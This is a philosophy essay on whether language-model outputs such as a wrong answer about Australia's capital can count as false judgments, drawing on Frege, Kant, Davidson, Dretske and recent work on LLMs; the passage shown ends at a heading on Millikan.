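# Can the Outputs of Language Models Be Judgments That May Be False?

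## What discrimination, judgment and error are

In philosophy and logic, a judgment is the act of taking something to be true. Whether it is correct depends on how things are, so someone who judges that a shop is open is correct only if it is open. Language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce sentences that look just like expressions of judgments, and philosophers disagree about whether the models are judging anything. They disagree partly about the machines and partly about judgment itself, because many philosophers tie judging to the possibility of being wrong, and some add that whoever judges must be able to recognise a mistake as a mistake.

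Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia and the output is "Sydney". The user asks whether it is sure, and the next output states that the earlier answer was wrong and the capital is Canberra. A natural description is that the model made a false judgment and then corrected it. Another is that a program produced different text in response to different inputs, and only the user took anything to be true. The outputs fit both descriptions, so choosing between them requires an account of what judging involves and evidence about what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

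### Discrimination

Discrimination means responding differently to different kinds of thing. Where the responses sort things into classes, psychologists also call it categorisation. A thermostat discriminates when it turns the heating on below a set temperature and off above it. So does a pigeon that has learned to peck at pictures with trees in them because an experimenter gave it grain only for those pecks. A parrot can learn to make the sound "red" when a trainer holds up something red. The American philosopher Robert Brandom uses this case to ask what a claim adds to a reliable response.

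The pigeon's task is far harder than the thermostat's, because no single physical measurement separates pictures with trees from pictures without them. The parrot differs from the thermostat in that its response is an English word. Neither difference amounts to taking something to be true. Pigeons may judge that there is a tree in the picture, but their pecking alone doesn't show that they do, because a bird with only a well-trained habit would peck the same way. Language models discriminate too, and nobody in the debate denies it. A model that produces "Paris" when the question is about France and "Rome" when it is about Italy is responding differently to different questions.

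### A thought and the act of acknowledging it

The usual account of what judgment adds comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925). He called what a declarative sentence expresses, the part of its content that is true or false, a "thought". A thought in this sense is not a mental event, and many people can have the same one. In "Negation", reprinted in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (1960), Frege separates grasping a thought, which is understanding it, from acknowledging its truth, which is judging. He remarks that years of laborious investigation may come between the two. A mathematician, for example, can understand a conjecture for decades before she accepts it. Frege also insists that a judgment is an act. It happens at a particular time and needs a subject to perform it.

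Frege's logical notation of 1879 has a separate sign for the act of judging. A horizontal stroke introduces a content, such as that unlike magnetic poles attract each other, and a short vertical stroke at its left end turns the content into a judgment. Without the vertical stroke, the writer just presents the idea to the reader, who may draw inferences from it or test it. Only contents that can be true or false can take the vertical stroke, which excludes ideas such as "house".

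English has no such stroke. A declarative sentence normally carries the force of an assertion, but the same words can occur without it. The entry *Assertion* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", whose speaker leaves open whether it is raining. Similarly, someone can say "If Sydney is the capital of Australia, then the parliament sits in Sydney" without making any mistake about Australia, although the first clause is false on its own. Frege's example is "3 is greater than 5", which has a false sense even when nobody asserts it.

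"Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whoever or whatever produces it, because its truth depends on what the words mean in English and which city is the capital. It is false as a wrong option on a quiz card or when a child copies it out for handwriting practice. (The bare output "Sydney" expresses a complete thought only because the user's question supplies the rest.) Some linguists and philosophers doubt that a language model's output means anything at all, since the model learned from text alone. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys this dispute and presents the opposing view that a model's words inherit their reference from the human writing in its training data. Even those who doubt that the output has meaning can agree that a reader who takes it as an English sentence is reading a false one. But since the sentence would be false even if no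 one had judged anything, its falsity doesn't show that whatever produced it made a judgment.

The fact that a computer contains only electrical activity is not enough to show that it makes no judgments. In an 1897 fragment included in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege compares the motion of atoms in his own brain to an eddy in a river and calls it absurd to describe either as true. If this ruled out judgment in machines, it would also rule it out in people.

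Frege's definition seems to make false judgment impossible, because nobody can acknowledge the truth of something that is not true. The article *Frege, the self-consciousness of judgement, and the indefinability of truth* (2021) describes two camps among his readers. Thomas Ricketts and Mark Textor accept that false judgment is impossible, and Textor treats a false judgment as a failed attempt at judging. Michael Dummett thought that view too absurd to ascribe to Frege, and Michael Kremer argues that the German verb *anerkennen* can be read more weakly, so that to judge is to hold something true. The article proposes that Frege was describing judgment from the judging person's point of view. A person who judges that Sydney is the capital understands herself to be recognising a fact, while an onlooker can see that she has a false belief. To ask whether false outputs can be judgments, we need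 Kremer's weaker reading, because if false judgments were not judgments at all, "Sydney" could not be a judgment even when a person gave the answer.

Judgment is closely related to belief and assertion. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that believing something need not involve thinking about it. Someone who learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia still believes it while asleep, but she judges that it is when the question comes up. Assertion is the public act of putting something forward as true. In the 1897 fragment, Frege calls it the communication of a judgment, which closely fits sincere speech. But a liar asserts what he believes is false, and people judge many things that they never mention. "Output" means the text that a model produces,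 whether or not there is any judgment, belief or assertion behind it.

Judgment in this sense does not require the "good judgment" that people praise in an experienced doctor. A gullible person who takes a silly rumour to be true has still judged, though badly. Some philosophers reserve the word "judgment" for acts that involve a responsible care for truth, but that is a substantive claim and needs an argument.

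### Three grades of error

A thermostat hung too near a lamp registers 23 degrees while the rest of the room is at 17, so the heating stays off. The householder says it has got the temperature wrong, because she wants it to track the room. If she had wanted to know how warm the air beside the lamp was, the same reading would have been right. This is outside-standard error, in which the standard belongs to a designer or an observer. A change in what that person wants can turn the error into a success without any change in the device.

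Misrepresentation is a more demanding notion. A state misrepresents when it is false by its own correctness condition, which is what must be the case for that state to be true or accurate. Whether the state meets this condition does not depend on an observer's purposes. Belief is the clearest example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* says that a belief is true if and only if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and is otherwise false.

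Millière and Buckner discuss a simpler creature, a frog with a neural state that flies cause and bees occasionally cause too. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and would always be correct. To say that the frog makes a mistake, we need a reason to think that the state's function is to detect only flies. Many philosophers look for that reason in a history of selection, through evolution or learning, that preserved the state because it helped the frog respond to flies. On this view, the frog misrepresents the bee even though it doesn't know that it does. The border between this kind of error and outside-standard error is open to dispute, because Millière and Buckner also allow that a designer's intentions might give some artificial systems such a function. A philosopher who accepts this could say that the thermostat misrepresents the room after all.

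Error recognition is taking one's own earlier response to have been wrong. Merely changing the response is not enough, though the two are easily confused. The thermostat by the lamp will turn the heating on once somebody moves the lamp, but it does not treat its earlier reading as a mistake. People can also change an answer without recognising an error. A nervous pupil asked for the capital of Australia might say "Sydney", see the teacher frown and try "Canberra" without having a view about either city. If she instead remembers where the parliament sits and concludes from this that her first answer was false, she has recognised an error. That recognition is itself a judgment and can be mistaken, as when someone under pressure comes to think that a correct answer was wrong.

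In the Australian example, "Sydney" is certainly an error by an outside standard, since the user wanted the capital and did not get it. The output alone doesn't show whether any state of the model was false by its own correctness condition. The second output is worded as if the model had recognized an error, but a nervous pupil could use the same words without recognizing one.

### How a language model produces text

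A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple computing units with numerical weights on the connections between them. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Software then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence, until the answer is complete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the sample someone sees. Suppose the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55, "Sydney" 0.40 and "Melbourne" 0.05. A system that always picks the most likely token will produce "Canberra". One that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will produce "Sydney" in about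 four conversations out of ten. Developers can also adjust a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the chance of "Sydney" drops to about 34 per cent. The network has computed the same thing in every case. If "Sydney" was an unlucky draw from a distribution that favoured "Canberra", it is hard to say that the model took Sydney to be the capital. Without further argument, it is also hard to say that the model took Canberra to be the capital.

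The weights come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them to make the actual next token more probable at each step through a body of text, often trillions of words long. The penalty at each step is −log P for the token that came next. With the numbers above (and natural logarithms), it is 0.60 where the text continues with "Canberra" and 0.92 where it continues with "Sydney". The formula does not measure truth, so training on a web page that gets the capital wrong makes "Sydney" more probable. Still, accurate texts about Australia presumably outnumber inaccurate ones, and a network that keeps track of facts may predict them better. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a system can only predict tokens from the fact that its developers pretrained it to do so, which they call the redescription fallacy.

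A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore post-train it, first on examples of requests with good responses and then on human rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Lin points out that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter on top of them. After post-training, a model might output "I was wrong" because the training strengthened some internal process that checks an answer against what the weights encode, or because it made an apology a likely continuation whenever a user expresses doubt.

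The weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The word "Canberra" in the second output affects the rest of that conversation because it is now part of the input. Another user who asks the same question a minute later may still get "Sydney", unless the product stores notes separately and feeds them back in. By contrast, a person who discovers such a mistake normally keeps the corrected belief.

Many recent models also produce a reasoning trace before the answer. They learn to do this in post-training, and Millière and Buckner report that such models consistently outperform others on reasoning tasks. Each step of the trace becomes input for the next, so a trace might contain "Sydney", then an objection, then "Canberra", and the user would see only the final answer. Millière and Buckner also cite experiments in which the meaning and logical validity of the trace had surprisingly little connection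 with whether the final answer was correct, and in which models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces. A trace that reads like a record of someone catching a mistake may therefore not be one.

Finally, developers often connect a model to tools. The surrounding software treats certain outputs as commands, such as a command to run a web search, and inserts the results into the next input. If the question "are you sure?" triggered a search, the word "Canberra" may have come from a page that the search returned. In that case, the correction depended at least as much on the page as on the model's weights.

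## The argument that judging requires knowing one could be wrong

Some philosophers hold that a creature with no idea that it could be wrong does not judge anything, however well it sorts one kind of thing from another. A frog that snaps at a bee can presumably be wrong about the bee without ever finding out, but on this view that kind of error is not enough for a false judgment. If these philosophers are right, a language model that produces "Sydney" has made a false judgment only if it has some grasp of what it would mean for that answer to be false.

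### Kant's ox

Immanuel Kant ended his 1762 essay *The False Subtlety of the Four Syllogistic Figures* with a reply to G. F. Meier, a German philosopher who credited animals with concepts. Browning reconstructs the exchange in *Meier, Reimarus and Kant on Animal Minds*. Meier had argued that an ox that can pick out its own stall has a concept of it. Kant answered that it is not enough for the door to appear clearly to the ox. The ox would have to recognise the door as a mark of the building, which would require judging that this door belongs to this stable. He thought no animal could make such a judgment.

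Kant then separates two ways of telling things apart. A creature differentiates physically when different representations drive it to act differently, as when the ox walks to one door and not to another. It differentiates logically when it recognises that one thing is not another, which always requires a negative judgment. Kant traces this second ability to "inner sense", the power to make one's own representations the objects of one's thought. People differentiate physically too. In notes that his student Herder took at his lectures, Kant compares animals with people deep in thought, who distinguish things without being conscious of doing so.

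Scholars disagree about what this leaves the ox capable of. Browning concludes that Kant, at least in the early 1760s, denied animals any consciousness. McLear, in *Animals and Objectivity*, reads Kant as allowing animals more, partly because a later text grants that they are acquainted with objects although they do not cognise them. McLear also distinguishes several senses of "objective". In one sense, a representation is objective merely because it has correctness conditions. A much more demanding sense requires the subject to be able to state a condition and to know that her representation meets it. On McLear's reading, Kant denies animals the demanding kind of objectivity but can allow them simpler kinds, so an ox could get its stable wrong and have no way of knowing it.

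Kant is writing here about recognising differences and does not say that a judge must have the idea of a mistake. But the two are closely related, since an ox that never recognises that one stable is not another could hardly recognise that it had gone to the wrong one.

### Davidson's three premises

Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher of language and mind, made the idea of error a condition of thinking anything at all. He had already tied belief to language in "Thought and Talk" (1975). The argument that Davidson gives in *Rational Animals* (1982) comes down to three premises:

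1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have the idea of objective truth, which is the idea that things are a certain way whatever anyone believes.
3. To have the idea of objective truth, a creature must have language.

It follows that only creatures with language have beliefs. The conclusion also covers judgment, because Davidson holds that every attitude towards something that could be true or false, including hoping and wondering, depends on a background of beliefs. He puts the word "argument" in quotation marks, admits that a critic could challenge his reasoning at several points, and does not claim to have proved any of this.

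To support the first premise, he describes a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. A loud noise could have startled the man whatever he believed, but he could not have been surprised without having believed something. He must also be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, which takes more than losing the earlier belief. So he must come to believe that his earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, and having it requires the concept of belief.

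The same example supports the second premise. The man's belief was true only if there was a coin in his pocket. When he sees that his belief did not match the facts, he shows that he has the idea of a reality that does not depend on what he believes. This premise is hard to deny if the "concept of belief" means the concept of a state that can be true or false.

Davidson uses "surprise" to mean recognizing one's own error, and he holds that being liable to it is both necessary and sufficient for thought in general. He claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without sometimes being surprised in this way, but he does not require surprise on every occasion. People believe countless things without reflecting on their beliefs, and he denies that thinking something requires also thinking that one thinks it.

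The argument depends mostly on that claim, and Davidson gives little support for it. We can apparently describe a creature that believes something, drops the belief when the evidence turns against it and never notices the contrast. In his own account of the coin, Davidson treats losing a belief and noticing that it was false as two steps. To defend the first premise, he has to show that no creature could lose beliefs throughout its life without ever noticing that one was false.

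### A dog, some children and Glock's reply

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm had described a dog that seems to do just that. The dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, and barks up into the oak. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. If that description is right, the dog has a false belief, since the cat is in the maple, and nothing in the story suggests that the dog has any views about its beliefs.

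Davidson first asks what the dog is supposed to believe. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, but a person who didn't know its age could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. Philosophers call belief reports semantically opaque because swapping one description of a thing for another can make a true report false. In the dog's case, it is hard to make sense of asking which description is right. Davidson adds that nobody can think of something as a tree without many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and burn. We have no idea how to find out whether a dog has these beliefs.

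These difficulties concern how rich an animal's beliefs could be, and Davidson concedes that they suggest only that there "probably can't be much thought without language". He also concedes that we explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no practical alternative. But he points out that an ignorant observer might explain a heat-seeking missile the same way and be wrong. The missile moves as it does because its designers had the desire and beliefs that the observer attributes to it.

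Malcolm allowed that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, but not that it has the thought that the cat is there. He took having the thought to require awareness of one's own awareness, and therefore language. Davidson denies that a creature can have beliefs without being capable of such thoughts. Pompe-Alama (2015) accepts that a thinker may need the concept of belief to recognise that she has beliefs, or to attribute them to herself, but asks why she should need it simply to have them. Nobody needs the concept of digestion to digest. Davidson's best answer is that a belief, unlike digestion, can be false, and that this possibility has to mean something to the believer. Tyler Burge holds instead that a creature's state can be inaccurate even if the possibility of error means nothing to the creature.

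Small children pose another problem for the argument. In the standard test of false-belief understanding, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave, and then sees someone move the marble to a box. Most three-year-olds say the doll will look in the box, and children usually begin to choose the basket at around four. Yet three-year-olds talk fluently, and it would be strange to say that a boy who asks for the juice in the fridge has no belief about where the juice is. If the test measures whether a child has the concept of belief, the first premise looks false.

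A defender can say that the test measures more than Davidson needs, and that a vague sense of how things really are is enough. But a baby who reaches behind a cushion for a toy may already treat the toy as being there whether or not she can see it, and she has no language. This weaker reading therefore makes the third premise harder to defend. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies considers three readings of "concept of belief": the one used in research on children's understanding of minds, a weaker one that requires only a conception of objective reality, and an intermediate one that requires an ability to attribute mental states. She concludes that, on each reading, analysis and evidence from developmental and comparative psychology make the argument unsound. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion does not follow.

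Davidson would have accepted part of the point about infants. He says a week-old baby is no more rational than a snail, and he regards a toddler's first words, such as "Mama" and "blue", as preliminaries to talk and thought, because the child does not yet distinguish what someone believes from what is true. The three-year-old is harder for him to account for, and his only available answer is his remark that there are borderline cases.

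In *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000), Hans-Johann Glock calls the claim that belief requires the concept of belief unconvincing. He thinks Davidson's other considerations do limit us to ascribing simple thoughts to animals. We report these thoughts in sentences whose connections go beyond anything in the animals' behaviour. In 2010, Glock turned to judgment itself and attacked the more general argument that having a thought requires having the concepts in it, and having concepts requires language. Against the first premise, he argues that we can sometimes ascribe a whole belief to an animal without ascribing to it every concept in our sentence. For example, we may be able to say that a dog believes the cat is in the oak without claiming that the dog has the concept of an oak.

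Against the second half, Glock proposes that having a concept is an ability to classify, which takes more than discriminating. Classifying is a deliberate and considered response to a range of options, and he argues that a creature can respond in this way without being able to answer questions. Judgment in this sense belongs to a kind of problem-solving that people share with some animals without language. An ape that looks from one box to another before opening one of them may be judging, whereas a pigeon that pecks by habit is not. (Colin Allen asks for something further, evidence that an animal detects its own sorting errors and learns from them.)

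Glock moves Kant's boundary to put some animals on the same side as people. Davidson could still object that the ape may be deciding what to do without taking anything to be true. This objection is weaker when the right choice depends only on where the food is and the ape chooses by working that out, because it is then hard to say what the ape is considering other than how things are. I think this puts the first premise in serious doubt but does not refute it.

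### Why Davidson thinks error takes company

The third premise needs its own defence, since a lone creature could apparently learn from the world that it was wrong. Davidson discusses the philosopher Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and has no language and no contact with anyone. Arthur finds a shiny metal that stays hard when he heats and hammers it. He paces, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thinks that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objects that Weiss's description assumes what it should prove, but he agrees on the important point that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflective thoughts.

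To keep the third premise, Davidson must therefore deny that a solitary, speechless creature could be surprised. He gives his reason in another essay, *Indeterminism and Antirealism*. When we say that someone responds in similar ways to different wolves, Davidson holds that the responses are similar because somebody else finds both the wolves and the responses similar. Two creatures that react to a wolf and to each other's reactions form a triangle with the wolf. One creature can then find that the other has reacted to a dog as if it were a wolf. Davidson thinks that without such a triangle there is no basis for calling a reaction right or wrong. He credits Wittgenstein with the idea.

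The triangle also helps to determine what a response is about. When a creature responds to a wolf, the causes of its response include the wolf, the light the wolf reflects, and the firing of nerves. If a second creature responds to the same wolf from another position, the two chains of causes meet at the wolf, which picks it out as what the responses are about. Davidson gives the example of teaching, in which one person points and asks what something is, the other answers "a cormorant", and the learner may need to point more times before getting it right. The teacher provides a test of success and failure that the learner could not have provided alone.

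This is a plausible account of how children learn which responses count as mistakes, but it is less convincing as a proof that nobody could discover mistakes any other way. Arthur's metal did not behave as he expected, and he needed no teacher to tell him so. Davidson can reply that nothing in Arthur's life settles whether he was wrong about the metal or has merely begun to treat it differently. But then the disagreement is about whether an objective standard has to be social, rather than about language. Two animals could also react to a wolf and to each other without speaking, so even if error requires other creatures, it would take a further argument to show that it requires language.

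### Models that talk about being wrong

Language models have the words for belief that the dog lacks, though they don't share its life among cats and trees. They use these words fluently, as when an output reads "I believed it was Sydney, but I was wrong", and researchers have even tested them on stories about characters with false beliefs. Davidson argues that thought requires language, but not that fluency is enough for thought. The language he requires involves more than producing sentences, since a thinker must also be able to interpret the speech and thoughts of others.

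Davidson (1990) addresses machines directly in *Turing's test*, an essay about the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing held that if the interrogator cannot tell them apart, we should say that the computer thinks. Davidson objects that a computer thinks only if it means something by its answers, and that typed answers cannot establish this. They show that it has mastered the syntax of the language, the rules for combining words. To find out what the words mean, an interpreter has to observe what in the shared world causes the computer's responses. If a message reads "There's a wolf", the interrogator cannot tell from the screen whether wolves, pictures of wolves or only other sentences cause the machine to produce it. Davidson adds that meaning anything requires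 a history of dealings with other people and with objects.

These are separate objections. One concerns evidence, since a machine that does think could fail to show it through a keyboard. The other concerns what thinking consists in, and Kuczynski replies to it directly in *Davidson on Turing* (2005). Kuczynski grants that causal connections can fix whom a thought is about. If John and his double each see a man, and the two men look exactly alike, each is thinking about the man who caused his own experience. But Kuczynski denies that a thinker must therefore be causally embedded in its surroundings to be rational at all, because the connection that settles which man John is thinking about need not be what enables John to think.

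Current systems also meet some of Davidson's requirements better than the computer he had in mind. Many accept photographs, so an interpreter can show a model a picture of a cormorant and check which name the model produces. Their training also slightly resembles his account of childhood, in which children discover "the magical power of making sounds adults find appropriate" and so earn rewards, because post-training rewards a model for answers that people rank highly. But those people are usually reading text, not looking at a bird that the model is also shown, and Davidson counted even the child's rewarded sounds only as preparation for thought.

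Davidson's missile example applies less well to language models. An output such as "I was wrong" does depend partly on human writers who really had been wrong, just as the missile's flight depends partly on its designers' beliefs. But Davidson objected to calling the missile a believer because doing so credits it with the potential for a rich range of behaviour that it lacks. A model that can discuss the coin, vary the story and explain why the man was surprised has a much richer range than any missile. That doesn't prove it has beliefs, but nobody can dismiss the suggestion on the grounds that its behaviour is too simple.

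### Surprise and surprisal

A quantity with a misleadingly similar name plays a central part in building these models. The surprisal of an event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a model gave it beforehand, and its unit is the bit. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. Suppose that a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.01 after the words "The capital of Australia is", and the next word in the training text turns out to be "Sydney". The surprisal is

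−log₂ 0.01 = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

If the text had continued with "Canberra", to which the model gave a probability of 0.95, the surprisal would have been about 0.07 bits. Surprisal, calculated here with base-2 logarithms, is the penalty that training reduces.

An outcome can have high surprisal without anyone having believed anything false. Every throw of a fair hundred-sided die has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, yet a player who knows the odds and expects no particular face has nothing to correct, whichever one comes up. The man with the empty pocket held a false belief, even if he never assigned a probability to there being a coin in his pocket.

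Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the penalty, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.012, its surprisal falls to about 6.4 bits. The training text in this example is wrong about Australia, so reducing the penalty makes the model less accurate on this point.

If the training text had contained "Canberra" where the model favoured "Sydney", the adjustment would have moved the model towards the truth, but the model still would not have recognised an error. The algorithm replaces the old weights with new ones, and nothing in that step represents the old distribution as mistaken. Davidson's man, by contrast, has to remember his old belief to see that it was false.

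That point about the adjustment leaves open what a network can do once training has finished. Evolution has produced animals that recognise errors, although it changes genes without recognising any. If anything in a language model resembles Davidson's surprise, it is more likely to occur within a conversation than during training. In a conversation, the network receives both the earlier answer "Sydney" and any evidence against it, so it at least has the two things it would need to contrast.

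### Must a thinker be rational?

For Davidson, a rational creature is one that has beliefs, desires and the like, and an irrational belief is possible only against a background of largely rational ones. In "Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think" (2024), Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang apply a related thought to language models. They argue that if language models think, they are rational, and also that if they think, they are not rational. It follows that they do not think. By "rational" Stoljar and Zhang mean that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, which requires that the premises entail the conclusion or give it some support.

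Stoljar and Zhang argue that a thinking model would not be rational, because its premises would all be about patterns in text. It would have to infer that Canberra is a capital city, which is a fact about Australia, from the fact that the word "Canberra" often follows certain other words. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would not be thinking about the world. However, it may not always be a mistake to draw conclusions about the world from text. What people write is often evidence about their subject, and a historian can learn about a vanished city from documents. But she needs background beliefs about how reliable the documents are, and Stoljar and Zhang can deny that a model has any.

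Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, attack the other premise, that a thinking model would be rational. They argue that anything irrational makes incorrect inferences, that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is thinking. They test the second claim against several theories of inference. On one theory, inferring means following a formal rule built into the mind, and that rule could be a bad one. For example, a mind might always infer "It rained" from "If it rained, the ground is wet" and "The ground is wet", although a garden hose would explain the wet ground equally well.

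That reply shows that a creature that reasons badly is thinking, but not that a creature could reason badly in most cases. Davidson could accept every step and still hold that if a creature's inferences seem nearly all incorrect, we have misdescribed it, because its supposed beliefs lack the logical connections that would give them content. Stoljar and Zhang similarly say that it would be better not to regard such a creature as a thinker. The dispute depends on whether a mind can have a bad rule at its centre, and Gottlieb and colleagues mostly assume that it can.

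They also describe a way of thinking that is neither rational nor irrational. In associative thought, one mental state activates another because the two have become linked, as the thought of Paris may bring France to mind. Reasons do not break such links. Someone who was sick after eating poisoned fish may feel ill at the smell of that fish for years, though she knows that the poison was to blame. Associations weaken through extinction, in which one item keeps appearing without the other, or through counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to an item. Gottlieb and colleagues propose that a mental transition is probably associative if only these methods can directly change it.

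They then consider ways of changing a language model. To them, further pretraining resembles extinction, because a model that has learned to continue "sleep" with "furiously" loses the habit after training on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". Post-training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response. Raising the temperature changes the outputs without targeting any particular transition, much as an electrode in the brain could disturb both reasoning and association. They conclude that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association.

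Conversation is the hard case for Gottlieb and colleagues, since a user seems able to give a model a reason. Given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, a model can continue with 4 and 9, as if it had found the rule y = 2x + 1. They admit that this does not look much like associative learning. They answer that something can be a thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly in its weights, and the weights do not change during a conversation. So a user who types that Baltimore is not in Texas has not given the model a reason it can act on.

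This is the weakest part of their case. A judgment is an act at a particular time, and fixed weights don't rule out such an act while the network is processing a sentence. A driver who hears that a road is closed and turns off has acted on a reason, even if he has forgotten it by evening. Gottlieb and colleagues count judgments among the thoughts they discuss, but their argument about conversation considers only standing beliefs. To extend it to judgments, they would have to show that the temporary states a network computes from a conversation cannot play the same role as the driver's short-lived belief.

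If Gottlieb and colleagues are nevertheless right that models only associate, a model outputs "I was wrong" after the question "are you sure?" roughly as it outputs "France" after "Paris". It would not have revised its answer for a reason. They would still allow that the model might be thinking. Davidson would not, because he holds that beliefs get their content from their logical relations to one another. On his view, thoughts that merely trigger each other would not have enough of those relations to be about Australia or anything else.

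## Whether a state can be false without anyone recognising it

Many philosophers of mind reject Davidson's strict condition for a weaker one, on which a creature can be in a false state without ever finding out, or even being able to understand what finding out would mean. Thought is still connected to error on this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often regard a capacity for misrepresentation as essential to representing anything. But if the creature doesn't hold its own states to a standard, something else has to make them false. That can't be an observer's wishes, because then the frog would be in the same position as the thermostat.

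### Why a mere effect cannot be wrong

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it. If a theatre's smoke machine makes someone in the audience believe there is a fire, that belief is false, but the smoke is not. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls things like smoke natural signs. As DeLancey explains in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, she holds that natural signs cannot be false but intentional signs, such as sentences, can be.

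Any state whose meaning consists only in its causes has the same limitation as smoke. Fred Dretske (1932–2013), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), identified the content of a signal with the condition at its source on which the signal depends in a lawful way. In his theory, a signal r carries the information that something is F only if

P(F | r) = 1,

given what the receiver already knows. If r can occur without F, it does not carry that information at all, so it can never carry it falsely.

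Now suppose that horses reliably trigger a certain mental response in a woman, which we can write as HORSE. One dark night, a cow in a field triggers it too. We want to say that she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But, as with the frog, if HORSE stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "horse or cow on a dark night", and she has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Jerry Fodor's "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984) with the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem. (A disjunction is a statement or description that joins alternatives with "or".)

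Better statistics don't solve it. If HORSE occurs a thousand times, 950 times because of horses and 50 times because of cows at night, then

P(horse | HORSE) = 0.95

P(horse or cow at night | HORSE) = 1.

Adding an alternative to a disjunction can never lower its probability, so a rule that picks the best-correlated content will always favour the content that leaves no room for error. If we count only what happens in daylight, we need a reason why daylight fixes the meaning and darkness does not. The reason can't be that people identify horses correctly in daylight, because that assumes we already know what HORSE means.

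In 1987 Fodor offered his own solution, which he called asymmetric dependence. Cows at night trigger HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped triggering it, so would the cows, but if the cows stopped, perhaps because someone put a lamp in the field, horses would still trigger it. Fodor took this one-way dependence to show that HORSE means horse. Philosophers still disagree about whether he or anyone else succeeded. The post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, insisted that nobody had ever properly solved the problem. The post objects that they were ignoring a good deal of progress.

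### Dretske's bacteria

Dretske looked for the missing standard in a state's function. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), which Feser (2010) summarises, he starts from a faulty doorbell that rings when nobody is at the door. The ring carries no information about a visitor, but we still take it to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. We gave the bell this function, so Dretske turned to biological needs to find functions that don't come from us.

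His example is a marine bacterium containing tiny magnets that align it with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north also swims down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. If an experimenter holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacterium may swim up and die. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is less oxygen, they have misrepresented where that is, although the bacterium has no concept of oxygen or of a mistake.

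Dretske himself pointed out that the magnets respond directly only to the magnetic field, so we could also say that their function is to indicate the field's direction, which is normally enough to keep the bacterium alive. On that description, the magnets worked perfectly. Both descriptions fit the same evolutionary history, and Dretske concluded that the bacterium is too simple to provide a clear case of misrepresentation.

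Dretske thought learning could decide between such descriptions. Suppose a bird learns to avoid a foul-tasting beetle by its colour, later by its smell and later still by its buzz. Because the list of cues keeps growing, no fixed list can be what the bird's inner state has the function of indicating throughout. Only the beetle stays the same. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske extended this idea into an account of belief. As Stephen Stich describes it, conditioning can give an inner state control over a movement because the state indicates some feature of the world. Indicating that feature then becomes the state's function, and the state counts as a belief, "or at least a proto-belief".

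Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails. One reason to doubt the combination is that a state can perform its function while correlating poorly with what it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, mention animals that detect predators. If fleeing uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and failing to flee from a predator does harm equivalent to losing 1,000, then fleeing is better on average whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. The animal's alarm state could therefore be false ninety-nine times out of a hundred and still have helped its ancestors survive.

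### Millikan on what helped the users

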